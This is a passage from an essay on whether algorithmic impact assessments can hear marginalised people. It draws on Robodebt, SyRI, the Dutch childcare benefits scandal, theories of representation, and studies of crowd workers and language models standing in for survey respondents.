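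Their fieldwork and interviews with practitioners identified persistent problems with identification practices, infrastructure, uneven skills, and governance that depended on trust. From these they derived four preliminary principles. A system should adapt to material conditions, fit people's routines, reinforce shared knowledge, and take account of how people feel in the situation. These principles go well beyond supplying devices or teaching people to use them. They are early results from one setting, and interviews with practitioners can't establish whether patients would have chosen to register.

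Recognition by a clinic also does not give anyone a say elsewhere. *Stateless Stakeholders, Seen But Not Heard?*, a dissertation on the same people, also called the Sama Dilaut, examines how statelessness limits their participation in managing marine conservation and how the institutions in charge perceive and respond to them. The managers of a marine park may know that a community fishes there and still have no procedure for consulting people who are not citizens.

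### Groups that exist only in a model

Insurers in the Netherlands have charged higher rates to customers whose flat numbers contain certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A. These residents have probably never met and would have no reason to suspect they had anything in common. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, calls such people an "algorithmic group". Some of these groups have understandable definitions, such as dog owners, gamblers or single parents. Others are defined by patterns in mouse movements, web traffic or the pixels of a picture, and have no ordinary name. Wachter is concerned with groups of both kinds that do not match those protected by law, such as groups defined by sex or ethnicity.

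Wachter argues that membership of such a group is "artificially immutable". Like a person's age, it is beyond the person's control, but the cause is the way the model works rather than birth. Wachter gives five reasons for this:

- **Opacity:** nobody tells people which group they are in or what it means.
- **Vagueness:** a bank may say that online behaviour counts without saying which behaviour, or how much.
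- **Instability:** the model's rules change as it learns from new data.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility:** software may use signals such as eye movements, which people do not consciously control and do not know it is collecting.
- **Lack of a social concept:** society has no name for the category, so its members cannot attach a meaning to it.

*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), by Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, illustrates the possible unfairness with an imaginary electricity company. The company finds that 5% of customers who share certain traits, such as the type of car they own, left without a trace, owing about €1,000 on average. If it then demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in such a group, 95% of them must pay because of other people's debts. If the traits do not correlate with ethnicity or another protected characteristic, a check for discrimination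 on those grounds will not detect a problem.

Even members of a long-established group may not know that they share a disadvantage. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) that shoppers may not realise they pay more than others. A Roma customer who found out would still not know that Roma in general were paying more. Only someone able to compare many customers' prices could see the pattern.

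Several of Wachter's other examples, including lenders who looked at applicants' Facebook friends, come from press reports of 2012 and 2013, so they do not show how common such practices are now. It is also unclear how far these groups belong in the critics' argument. The tenant of flat 4A is affected and invisible, but is not necessarily marginalised, and may lose only a few euros a month.

Participation would also achieve less here than in the other cases. The tenants have no shared experience of being "4A people" to describe, and the group may disappear when the insurer retrains its model. They could still tell an assessor how the extra cost affects their household budgets, but the assessor needs access to the model to find them. The developer could list the customers who get the worst results from the model and look for what they have in common, without knowing in advance who they are.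 If someone asks for it, such a search may identify groups like this better than a public meeting would.

### When being recorded is dangerous

Some people don't want a system to notice them. An undocumented migrant may fear that a clinic will pass on their address. People sleeping rough may have a similar worry about software like San José's, which detects tents and lived-in vehicles. They may therefore see the advice to collect better data about marginalised groups as a threat.

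Part of this conflict goes away once we separate being visible to a system from being heard by its assessor. A person is visible if the system's data includes them, and heard if the assessor has learned from them how the system affects their life. The people in the police's custody photographs are visible, but that doesn't mean they are heard. Participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops could discuss facial recognition without adding their faces to a police database, and an assessor can interview an undocumented patient without recording a name. Critics of identity schemes, whom Manby cites, use the phrase "inclusion without voice" for people who are visible but not heard.

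There are several reasons to give people a right not to be recorded, at least when they are in serious danger. Organisations can keep records longer than they need them or use them for new purposes. The police inspectors found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, which suggests that promises of deletion may be unreliable. The European Network on Statelessness' *Will Digital ID help Stateless People?* warns that states can use digital identity systems for surveillance and repression. It adds that people often have to enrol to use public services, including health care. Patients who must enrol to see a doctor have not meaningfully consented to being recorded.

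Being recorded can also worsen someone's legal position. India's biometric identity scheme, Aadhaar, was originally meant to register all residents without asking their nationality. Manby argues that once registration entitles people to benefits, officials and others soon treat it as a proxy for citizenship. Issuing cards marked "stateless" is also risky, because the label can become a second-class status that children inherit if holders have no assured route to nationality.

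Other reasons concern control over one's own identity. A woman at the Brighton workshop had fought 30 years earlier to change the sex on her passport and did not want a new system to record that she had once been a man. Another participant said that people in view of a camera become less willing to act outside accepted norms.

Removing names from phone data may not protect a community, since a map of anonymous phones can still show where its members live. Drawing mainly on cases from low- and middle-income countries, Taylor (2016) argues in *Safety in Numbers?* that privacy must cover groups as well as individuals. If so, one person's consent may not be enough, because that person's data can expose neighbours who refused.

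Staying out of the records also has disadvantages, and Manby does not recommend it as a general solution, because people usually need proof of their birthplace and parentage to establish a nationality. Manby wants universal birth registration, help for people who arrive at a service desk without papers, and a right of appeal. One possible compromise is what Manby calls functional identity, such as a health card that a clinic issues to anyone it treats and that proves nothing else. The Bajau Laut's registration could work this way if the clinic kept the data to itself, though a biometric record is easier than a paper card to match with another database.

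Bias can also go undetected when people refuse to let a system record which group they belong to. Suppose half of the group of 200 people refuse, and the system makes errors about 20% of those who agree and 40% of those who refuse. The true error rate for the group is 30%, but the assessor will measure 20%. The measured rate will often be too low, because people who have had bad experiences with an institution have more reason to avoid its records. If everyone refuses, the assessor sees only the reassuring 5% for the whole population. Legal limits on recording this data can have the same effect, so the EU has rules on when developers may use sensitive data to test for bias.

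The police test suggests a partial solution. The National Physical Laboratory could measure the error rate for Black women because 60 of them had stated their ethnicity and given informed consent to the use of their images, so the police did not have to record the ethnicity of every passer-by. But the comparison photographs were of about 116,000 people whom the police had once detained, and the volunteers were actors, extras and cadets. An unrepresentative group of volunteers matters little when the test concerns the shape of a face, but it would matter a great deal in a test of welfare software, where errors may depend on irregular work, missing papers or frequent changes of address, and where the people with the most irregular lives are the least likely to volunteer. For some of them, an assessor may have to rely on anonymous accounts of what went wrong, without a reliable estimate of how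 often it happens.

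## Why affected people often cannot understand or contest a system

An assessor who wants to hear what went wrong will usually look first at complaints and appeals. Critics of impact assessment think this record is thinnest for the people most exposed to harm, because they often cannot understand a system (premise 2 of the argument) or contest it (premise 3). But "cannot" covers several different obstacles. To contest a system, a person has to:

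- know that a system played a part in the decision
- grasp the grounds for the decision
- be able to say what is wrong with it
- have a route to someone who can change it
- afford the time, money and evidence that the route demands
- dare to use it

Failing just one of these conditions can keep someone out of the record. People can sometimes appeal without knowing that software was involved, as Choudhury did after Thames Valley Police arrested him. But such an appeal concerns the arrest or the lost payment, and an assessor may never connect it to the system.

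### Counting complaints

Suppose that fraud software wrongly flags 1,000 people in each of two groups. People in one group have less education, less money and less contact with officials who listen to them, so fewer of them get through each stage:

| | Worse-placed group | Better-placed group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Learn of the system | 400 (40%) | 900 (90%) |
| Understand the grounds | 200 (50% of those) | 720 (80% of those) |
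| Complain | 40 (20% of those) | 360 (50% of those) |

An assessor who counts complaints will conclude that the better-placed group suffered nine times as much harm, although both groups were harmed equally. The gap is no larger than two and a half to one at any single stage, but the gaps multiply. Even if the software wrongly flagged three times as many people in the worse-placed group, that group would send only 120 complaints, and the assessor would still conclude that the other group was harmed more.

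For the same reason, improving only one stage achieves less than it might seem to. If the city told 90% of the worse-placed group about the system and changed nothing else, complaints would rise from 40 to 90. Improving only the explanations would raise them to 64, and increasing only people's willingness to complain would raise them to 100. It would take all three changes to reach 360.

The assessor could correct the count by dividing it by the share of wronged people who complain, which is 4% in one group and 36% in the other. But the assessor can't learn that share from complaints alone. To estimate it, the city would have to draw a random sample of flagged cases, including those nobody complained about, and check how many flags were wrong. This is feasible because the city has a list of the people it flagged.

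These percentages are invented, but real appeal rates can be low. The American health-policy organisation KFF studied Medicare Advantage, the private version of the country's public insurance for older people. In 2023 the insurers wholly or partly refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients, or doctors on their behalf, appealed against about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed about 82% of those at least in part. The other refusals may have been wrong less often, because people presumably appeal when they have a strong case. The figures also combine refusals in which software had a part with refusals by staff alone, so they don't isolate the effect of algorithms. They are still evidence that most people accept a refusal even where appeals usually succeed.

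### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, is probably the best-documented failure of this kind. A royal commission into the scheme heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which explains the method.

The Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits had declared with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office, and asked people to explain any discrepancy online. If someone did not reply, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period, often a whole financial year. It raised a debt wherever the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefits. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned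 in each fortnight.

A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefit for the other half. Her employer reports A$13,000, which the system averages to A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the rules let a claimant earn A$300 a fortnight before cutting the benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar, the system would calculate a debt of A$100 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$1,300. The department also added a 10% penalty, so she would be billed A$1,430 even though she owes nothing.

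The mistake is easy to see with simple division, but the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Some people made things worse for themselves by confirming their employer's figure, which was correct for the year, because the system then averaged it without warning them. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had reviewed.

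Many people never replied. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% contacted the department, which wrote to former claimants at old addresses or through online accounts they might no longer check. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards replying online. Some people first heard of the debt from a debt collector. The commission concluded from the pilot that about 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, according to extracts on the campaign group Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

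Those who did reply had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some claimants did not want to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits. Others could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The law blog Barnold Law (2022) quotes a person who told a Senate committee that they had paid in full "to get it over and done with", which the department would have recorded as a settled debt.

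Claimants could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had the power to set a debt aside. But they needed some idea of what had happened, which they could hardly get from the department's documents, and the confidence and capacity to ask for a review. Some managed this and won. Ministers in the Labor government, quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, said that the tribunal began to question averaging in 2016 and that Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, issued the first of five decisions against the method on 8 March 2017. Labor had a political interest in stressing how early its predecessors had been warned, but the commission also found that the department ignored such rulings.

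When people won at the tribunal, the department recalculated their debts but went on averaging everybody else's income, so contesting a debt did not change the system. The department also did not appeal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the tribunal's upper level would have made the rulings public. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so a claimant who received a letter the following month had no way to know that someone with the same complaint had already succeeded.

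The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent investigator, also failed to establish whether averaging was lawful. When he asked in 2017, officials gave him an explanation that the commission called untrue. He reported that the scheme's rules matched the legal requirements, and ministers then cited his report against their critics.

In 2019, two claimants challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In the first case, Masterton, the department reduced the debt to nil, hoping to end the proceedings before a judge could rule on averaging. The second, Amato, ended in a settlement, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

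### Finding words for the wrong

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that people can also lack the shared concepts they need to understand what is happening to them or explain it to others. Fricker considers this an injustice when the gap exists because people like them have had little part in forming those concepts. One of her examples is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When Wood applied for unemployment insurance, she could say on the form only that she had left for personal reasons, and the office turned her down. The women who organised around her case coined the term "sexual harassment".

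People whom an algorithm has wronged may not recognise the terms used to describe what happened to them. Gangadharan and Niklas (2019), in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, interviewed 30 representatives of European civil society organisations about data and discrimination. They had to rewrite their questions after four pilot interviews because none of the four interviewees understood or identified with the terms "algorithmic discrimination" and "data-driven discrimination". The interviewees worked professionally in human rights, so claimants were unlikely to have done better. However, the interviews date from 2017 and 2018, and the vocabulary has spread since.

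The main interviews also suggest that people who lack a term for something may still have the concept. Many of the organisations understood the new systems well enough as a continuation of how institutions had long treated the people these organisations worked with. Carmita Wood had no established way to describe the wrong itself, but a Robodebt claimant could fully object to the debt by saying "I earned nothing in May", without using the word "averaging".

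*The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 Dutch doctoral thesis, includes a study based on 24 interviews, 17 with people on unemployment-related benefits and seven with representatives of service providers, along with letters from municipalities and a book by a claimant. Most of the claimants did not know what their municipality had recorded about them or why. Only some knew that it sorted them into "personas", imaginary average clients, and that their persona affected how often a work coach contacted them and what help they got. One who did know cited a persona called Mohammed, who has post-traumatic stress disorder, and objected that "nobody is Mohammed", which is a strong criticism of planning for the average client.

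Claimants also had their own words for how officials treated them. They said they felt like thieves when officials demanded information from them and like toddlers when they asked officials for it. Fricker's gap probably matters most when a wrong is visible only by comparing many cases, as with the Dutch tenants whose flat numbers raised their insurance premiums.

### Standing and silence

People can know exactly what is wrong with a system and still be unable to get it fixed. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the philosopher Iris Marion Young listed powerlessness among five forms of oppression. In her account, powerless people take orders but seldom have the right to give them, and they have little chance to develop and use their abilities at work. They also lack the standing of professionals, so others treat them with less respect even outside work.

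One of Kersing's interviewees, a former claimant who had become a budget coach at a neighbourhood centre, had telephoned the municipality both as a coach and as a mother. Officials took her less seriously when she called as a mother. Another claimant asked to see everything the municipality held about them. The official told them to choose a department, which they could not sensibly do without knowing what each one had. A clearer explanation of the software would not have helped either person much.

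The political scientist John Gaventa asked why people in such positions so often stay quiet. *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) studies a coal valley in Appalachia where a British-owned company held most of the land and poor families had seldom protested. Gaventa argued that the families stayed quiet because of the power held over them, not because they accepted the arrangement. The company and its allies won the open disputes and kept other grievances from becoming disputes, and after repeated defeats people stopped expecting anything else. One way to tell resignation from consent is to see whether people speak up once the pressure eases.

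Kersing describes how benefit claimants try to please, fight or withdraw from a municipality that keeps asking for data, or call in someone else. Only fighting reliably produces a complaint in the claimant's own name. Claimants who try to please bring doctors' letters and a bag of medicines to meetings because they are afraid of losing their benefits. Those who withdraw reveal as little as they can, and pay in cash so that officials will not comment on what they buy. Both groups would probably appear in the municipality's records as people with no objection to the system.

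Kersing's team struggled to find claimants to interview because the childcare benefits scandal had made them anxious about the subject. Some were too frightened to talk, and the team spoke to service providers partly to learn about these people indirectly. The most fearful people are therefore probably missing from the study. People who have had no trouble may be missing too, and the study can't show how common each tactic is.

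The Dutch childcare benefits scandal gave claimants good reason to be afraid. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office stopped parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. Kersing lists the Netherlands among the countries where using algorithms to detect fraud led to scandals, but software was only part of the cause. Herstel Toeslagen, the government's redress service for the parents, says that when the tax office suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, the office stopped paying every parent registered there before checking whether any of them had done anything wrong. It then lost or mishandled the papers parents sent in and took a very long time to answer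 their objections.

Parents who asked the Dutch tax office for its reasons got little explanation. It sent some of them dossiers with much of the text blacked out, according to NL Times' *Anger over blacked-out dossiers sent to tax office profiling victims* (2019). More than six years later, it was still withholding documents that explain why it had labelled parents as guilty of wilful misconduct or gross negligence, according to Leiden University's *Parents in Dutch child benefits affair penalised again* (2026). Without these documents, lawyers struggle to argue a claim and courts cannot consider all the facts. Even parents who know they were wronged, have a way to bring a claim and, in many cases, have a lawyer face these obstacles.

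The compensation scheme offers a rough version of Gaventa's test. When the cabinet decided in 2020 to pay the victims, it expected several thousand, but 44,000 people eventually received money. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. If NRC's sources are right, the number of recipients overstates the hidden harm, and the true number of victims is at most about 24,000, still several times what the cabinet expected. An assessor who relies on claims can underestimate the harm because fear keeps victims from claiming, or overestimate it because a payment of €30,000 or more attracts claims from people who were not victims.

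### The case against SyRI

Marginalised people can sometimes contest systems they do not understand, as the successful challenge to SyRI shows. The Dutch government introduced this system in 2014 to look for welfare fraud in particular neighbourhoods. It combined records on work, debts, housing, benefits and much else, and produced a list of people to investigate. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes how little the residents could find out. The ministry announced each project in the online official gazette, but municipalities did not have to tell residents. The government kept a register of the people SyRI had flagged, and residents could check whether they were in it, but only those who already suspected something would think to ask, and even they could not find out why they had been flagged.

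In 2017 the ministry decided to keep the risk models secret. The responsible minister argued that fraudsters would change their behaviour if they knew what the system looked for. This argument has some force against publishing every indicator in advance. It has much less against telling an individual afterwards why an investigator has called, when the reason may be as innocent as a broken water meter. (The state's own examples of suspicious data included low water use, because a claimant who uses hardly any water may in fact be living with somebody else.)

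Early in 2018 a group of civil rights organisations sued the state and started a publicity campaign. They had learned from freedom of information requests that officials used SyRI mainly in low-income neighbourhoods. The United Nations expert on extreme poverty wrote to the court in support of their case. On 5 February 2020 the court in The Hague ordered an immediate halt to SyRI. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the legislation too opaque, too hard to verify and too weak in its safeguards to justify intruding into people's private lives.

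The organisations won without seeing the risk models. One of the main grounds for stopping the system was its secrecy, which had also prevented residents from challenging being flagged.

However, the organisations that won the SyRI case had lawyers, and winning took two years. They may not have spoken for the residents. The state may also have found SyRI easier to give up than a system it relied on. SyRI had completed only two projects in five years, and the newspaper De Volkskrant found that they had not uncovered any new fraud. In April 2020 the government introduced a bill that critics immediately called "Super SyRI". The government had got round an earlier defeat in much the same way, by passing a law after a forerunner of SyRI was ruled illegal in 2007.

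### Understanding, or information?

Robodebt's critics did not need technical training to see its flaws either. In December 2016, three months after the scheme's full launch, the national council that represents welfare charities wrote to the minister to warn that income averaging produced wrong debts and that people could not easily recover pay records from years before. Government lawyers had already doubted the method's legality in 2014. The scheme continued for almost three years after the council's letter.

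How much a challenger has to understand depends on the challenge:

| Objection | What the challenger has to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The result is wrong | Their own circumstances | "I earned nothing in May" |
| The premise is wrong | What the system assumes | Annual pay does not show what someone earned each fortnight |
| The system is unlawful | What the law requires | The case against SyRI |
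| The system treats a group worse | Results for many people | Rotterdam's risk scores |

In the Rotterdam case, which Kersing mentions, journalists found in 2023 that the city's welfare fraud algorithm discriminated against young single mothers, who were more likely than others to face a re-examination. Any of these women could have complained about an intrusive check, but she could not have seen from her own file that the algorithm singled out mothers like her. Unlike a complaint about an intrusive check, an objection to that discrimination clearly requires data and some statistical skill.

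"Unable" is therefore a poor word for most of the obstacles in these cases. The Australian department left the calculation out of its notices, the Dutch ministry classified its models, and the Dutch tax office blacked out its files. Each organisation chose to do this and could have chosen otherwise without any change in the people affected. Premise 2 would be more accurate if it said that organisations often do not give people the information they need. The cases from both countries support that claim well.

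Some of the claimants whom Kersing's team wanted to reach did not speak Dutch well enough for an interview, and some Robodebt recipients were too ill or distressed to open a dispute. Robodebt also does not show that people would understand a more complicated system. Its averaging took a single division, while a model that weighs hundreds of signals may be hard for even its own developer to understand. Publishing everything about such a model would still leave most claimants, and most lawyers, unable to say why it flagged a particular person.

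### Which remedies follow

If withheld information is the main obstacle, providing it is the simplest remedy. Mrs Ceylan, one of five benefit recipients who addressed a Rotterdam council committee in December 2021, asked for access to every file, note and notification that the city held about her. An earlier Dutch study that Kersing summarises found that claimants were more concerned about transparency than privacy, because they assumed that the municipality already knew everything about them.

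The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments using automated decisions say so on their websites, explain the process in plain language and give people a clear path to a review. It also recommended making the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Both measures are useful because claimants and experts can check different things. But a notice on a website will reach few of the people who never saw the department's letters, so the decision itself should include the explanation. One sentence would have been enough for the student with the A$1,430 debt: "We have assumed that you earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year."

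People who have information about a decision may still lack the money for a lawyer or the courage to challenge it. The commission asked the government to consider the public value of legal aid and community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding. Legal help can also improve people's understanding of a decision. The Senate committee that Barnold Law quotes heard that freedom of information requests were often the only way to learn about a debt, and that advocates used the answers to work out where the debt had come from and whether it was valid. The Dutch government now pays for lawyers for the parents in the childcare affair, but only in the compensation schemes. According to Herstel Toeslagen, this does not cover follow-up cases against a municipality or other disputes with the tax office, although a family that lost its benefits may well have both.

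People who are afraid to dispute a debt need a different remedy. According to extracts on Self Employed Australia's site, Robodebt claimants who did not arrange to repay within 28 days could lose part of their current benefits. The department could also seize tax refunds or stop debtors from leaving the country. Anyone thinking of disputing a debt had to consider that these things might happen before the dispute was settled. The commission proposed that the agency should not begin or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery. This would reduce the risk of complaining, even for people who never hire a lawyer.

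Collective action spreads the burden of contesting a system, and one person who comes forward can help many others. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 Robodebt claimants, an average of A$3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). This added to A$112 million from an earlier settlement, which had not taken account of what the royal commission later uncovered. The people who represented the class received between A$20,000 and A$25,000 each for years of inconvenience.

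The design of a collective remedy affects whom it reaches. The government's refunds in 2020 went to about 381,000 people, roughly three times as many as registered for the later compensation. This comparison is loose, since the two groups of eligible people may have differed. Still, refunds that the state pays from its own records should reach more of the people who would never have complained than refunds they have to claim.

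Class actions are also slow. The money arrived more than ten years after the first pilots, and an assessor working on a two-year cycle would have completed several assessments by then. The commission's proposal to publish important first-level tribunal decisions on social security could work much faster. If a claimant won in March, somebody who received the same letter in April could use the decision, and the assessor could read why both debts were wrong.

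## Whether others can speak for people who are absent

Australia's national council of welfare charities gave a minister an early warning about Robodebt's income averaging. Civil rights organisations brought the case against SyRI, and journalists discovered that Rotterdam's software singled out young single mothers. These cases count against premise 4 of the critics' argument, that nobody else reliably reports harms to people who can't easily complain themselves. The charities, organisations and journalists acted as stand-ins, a term for any person, organisation or model that represents affected people in their place.

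An assessor could ask a stand-in for facts, such as how many flagged families fall behind on their rent, or ask what those families want or would accept in exchange for less fraud. Someone who can report the facts well may still have no right to speak for the families about what they want or would accept.

### Four ways to represent somebody

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of "represent". A lawyer represents a claimant who has authorised her in writing. A councillor answers to voters, who can remove him. A panel of claimants chosen by lot represents other claimants by resembling them. A guardian acts in the interest of a child, who can neither appoint nor dismiss the guardian.

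Pitkin thought that authority, answerability and resemblance were each insufficient for representation. An authorised agent may serve a client badly, and representatives who know they must answer for a decision later still need some other basis for making it. Someone who resembles the claimants may do nothing for them. For Pitkin, representing people means acting in their interest while staying responsive to them, so a representative who repeatedly goes against their wishes owes them a good explanation.

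The usual stand-ins compare as follows:

| Stand-in | Authorised by the group | Answerable to it | Resembles it | Acts in its interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | No | No, to an employer or profession | Seldom | Perhaps, as the expert sees it |
| Frontline worker | No | No, to a manager | Sometimes | Often, within the office's rules |
| Charity | Only if members of the group run it | Mostly to trustees and funders | Varies | Usually its stated purpose |
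| Activist | Sometimes, by a meeting or membership | To supporters | Often in some respects | Yes, as the activist sees it |
| Paid crowd | No | No, to whoever pays | By chance | No duty to |
| Language model playing a persona | No | No | Only if its answers match | Depends on who runs it |

Few of these stand-ins have the authority to accept a harm on a group's behalf. But nobody needs that authority to report that an investigator held up a family's payment for two months, because the report is true or false whoever makes it. Premise 4 depends on whether the stand-in can find out about the harm and has a reason to report it. It still helps if the stand-in answers to the group, because its members can then correct mistakes.

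### Experts, caseworkers and charities

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger write in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* that most impact assessments rely on academic literature, company reports or expert judgement, and they object that experts can miss effects outside their own experience. This objection is a good one when the harm is what happens to a trans passenger at an airport scanner, but it is weaker in Rotterdam, where a single mother could not have found the pattern in her own file. Outsiders with data and statistical training are probably the best people to report a harm that shows up only across many cases.

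Caseworkers and other frontline staff hear about unpaid rent, but reporting it may mean criticising their own employer's software. Independent service providers, who have stood in for families in Allegheny County, can speak more freely. Kersing's team learned from them about Dutch claimants who were too frightened to be interviewed. But providers know only the people who come to them, and a claimant who hides from the municipality may avoid them too.

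Charities also hear from only some of the people they speak for. Suppose an advice centre sees 50 wrongly flagged families, and 45 of them complain about the wait. The centre would be right to report the wait as a serious harm, but it couldn't conclude that 90% of all wrongly flagged families have the same complaint, because it only sees families who know it exists, can get there and expect it to help. Some charities also depend on money from the government they would have to criticise.

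Even so, the Australian charities described the fault in Robodebt early and correctly. The scheme continued after their warning, which is evidence for a different premise, that governments ignore what they are told. Premise 4 is therefore too strong for large schemes that affect people whom charities already serve. It is more plausible for groups that exist only in a model, such as the Dutch tenants of flat 4A, because no charity speaks for them.

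### The problem of speaking for others

People who speak accurately for others can also harm them. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff discusses Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books, whatever she intended, disempowered Native authors, and she agreed.

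Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how people receive them. She also argues that privileged people often reinforce the difference in standing when they speak for less privileged people. For example, a welfare office that always calls the same charity may get accurate information for years without learning to take claimants seriously.

She leaves room for outsiders to speak, because silence can be a way of avoiding responsibility and may leave in place a harm they could have stopped. She asks would-be speakers to examine why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, remain accountable for it and look at its effects. An assessor could apply this advice by asking a charity how it knows what it reports, whether any claimants read its submission before it went in, and what happened if they disagreed.

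Even a member of the group may not be able to speak for the rest of it. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò explains that the member an institution consults has usually passed through several filters to get into the room, and the people those filters kept out are often worse off. Táíwò uses himself as an example. American immigration law favoured educated migrants, which helps explain the high level of education in the Nigerian community that raised him, and in turn his place in advanced classes at school. A colleague who defers to him as a Black man is not hearing from the Black Americans with the fewest advantages.

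He connects this with "elite capture", the tendency of a group's better-off members to gain control of resources or attention meant for the whole group. The Model Cities programmes fit this description because they drew more on better-off residents than on the very poor. A better-off member may report honestly and still leave out a harm that only poorer members suffer, such as losing a home over one late payment.

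Táíwò prefers to judge representation by what it achieves. In Flint, Michigan, officials had dismissed residents' complaints about their drinking water. The residents needed the water tested more than they needed a prominent place in the conversation, and they worked with scientists who could test it. In Pitkin's terms, the scientists did not have to resemble the residents, because they acted in the residents' interest and responded to what they said. Flint is a convenient example, though, because the residents all wanted the lead out of their water.

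### Paid crowds and written scenarios

If every expert has blind spots, an assessor could ask a larger and more varied group of people. In *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (2022), Barnett and Diakopoulos analysed comments that paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had written about algorithms used by American governments. Five workers read about each algorithm, rated whether it could have negative effects on society and explained their rating. The researchers removed explanations that gave no real reason, about a third of those collected across all the questions, and used software to group the remaining 2,560 explanations about social impact by topic.

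The workers' comments covered four kinds of topic: whether the effects were good or bad, the area of society affected, abstract types of impact, and concerns about algorithms, such as privacy and bias. Each additional worker added topics, but the total began to level off within the group of five. This could mean that the list was nearly complete, or only that the workers were similar people who had run out of ideas.

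An assessor who relies on crowd workers can easily miss a rare experience. Suppose only one worker in 100 knows what it is like to apply for benefits without a birth certificate. A random group of five has about a 5% chance of including such a person, and the assessor would need 299 workers to raise the chance to 95%. If nobody without papers works on the platform, recruiting more workers won't help. Crowd workers are a cheap way to lengthen an expert's list, but an assessor who already suspects that people without papers are at risk would do better to look for a few of them.

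Kieslich and colleagues propose asking people to write stories about a technology's future effects. Participants first read about what the technology can do, its limits and how it is expected to develop. They may also suggest remedies. Researchers then identify and count the impacts in the stories, and can compare what different groups wrote. In an earlier study, Kieslich and colleagues collected stories about AI in the news from 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators.

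A story can connect events that a form would list separately. A claimant might describe how a delayed payment leads to an overdrawn account, a bank charge, and then a quarrel with a landlord. Kieslich and colleagues want marginalised groups to take part, but acknowledge that some may be unable or unwilling. They add that the introductory material can bias the stories. A participant who reads mostly about inaccurate software will probably write about errors, even if an accurate system would hurt her in some other way. The method also costs money, because researchers have to pay participants and read what they write.

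### Language models in place of respondents

A welfare office could avoid most of these costs by giving a language model a persona, say a 24-year-old single mother with irregular work, and asking how a two-month wait would affect her. In *The illusion of artificial inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed proposals to replace human participants in research and product development with AI. The proposals aimed to lower costs and make data more diverse. Agnew and colleagues objected that replacing participants conflicts with the values behind involving them, including representation and inclusion. A better model would not remove this objection, because the mother would still have no influence even if the model predicted her answers perfectly.

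Accuracy matters a great deal for reporting facts, however, and Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) measured it in *Necessary for What?*. They gave eleven openly available models eight of a real person's survey answers and asked how that person had answered another question. In some runs, the models also received a 15-entry profile of the person, including age, race and religion. The questions came from two American surveys, one on economic inequality and the other on national identity. They then checked about 2,500 differences of at least five percentage points between groups of real respondents.

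Even with the full profile, the models missed 55% of these differences and reversed about 5%, so an assessor relying on them would correctly identify about 40 in every 100. For example, white respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that the federal government should not make reducing economic inequality a priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within five points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven models showed atheists as more likely to say so.

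The models did much better on people's circumstances than on their opinions. For the survey on inequality, Wang and colleagues compared them with a simple statistical model:

| Real differences reproduced | Typical language model | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances, such as debts and savings | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes, such as what the government should do | 22% | 77% |

The statistical model was trained on other people's answers to the same questions, so it could not replace a new survey. But its results show that the profiles and earlier answers contained much more information than the language models used.

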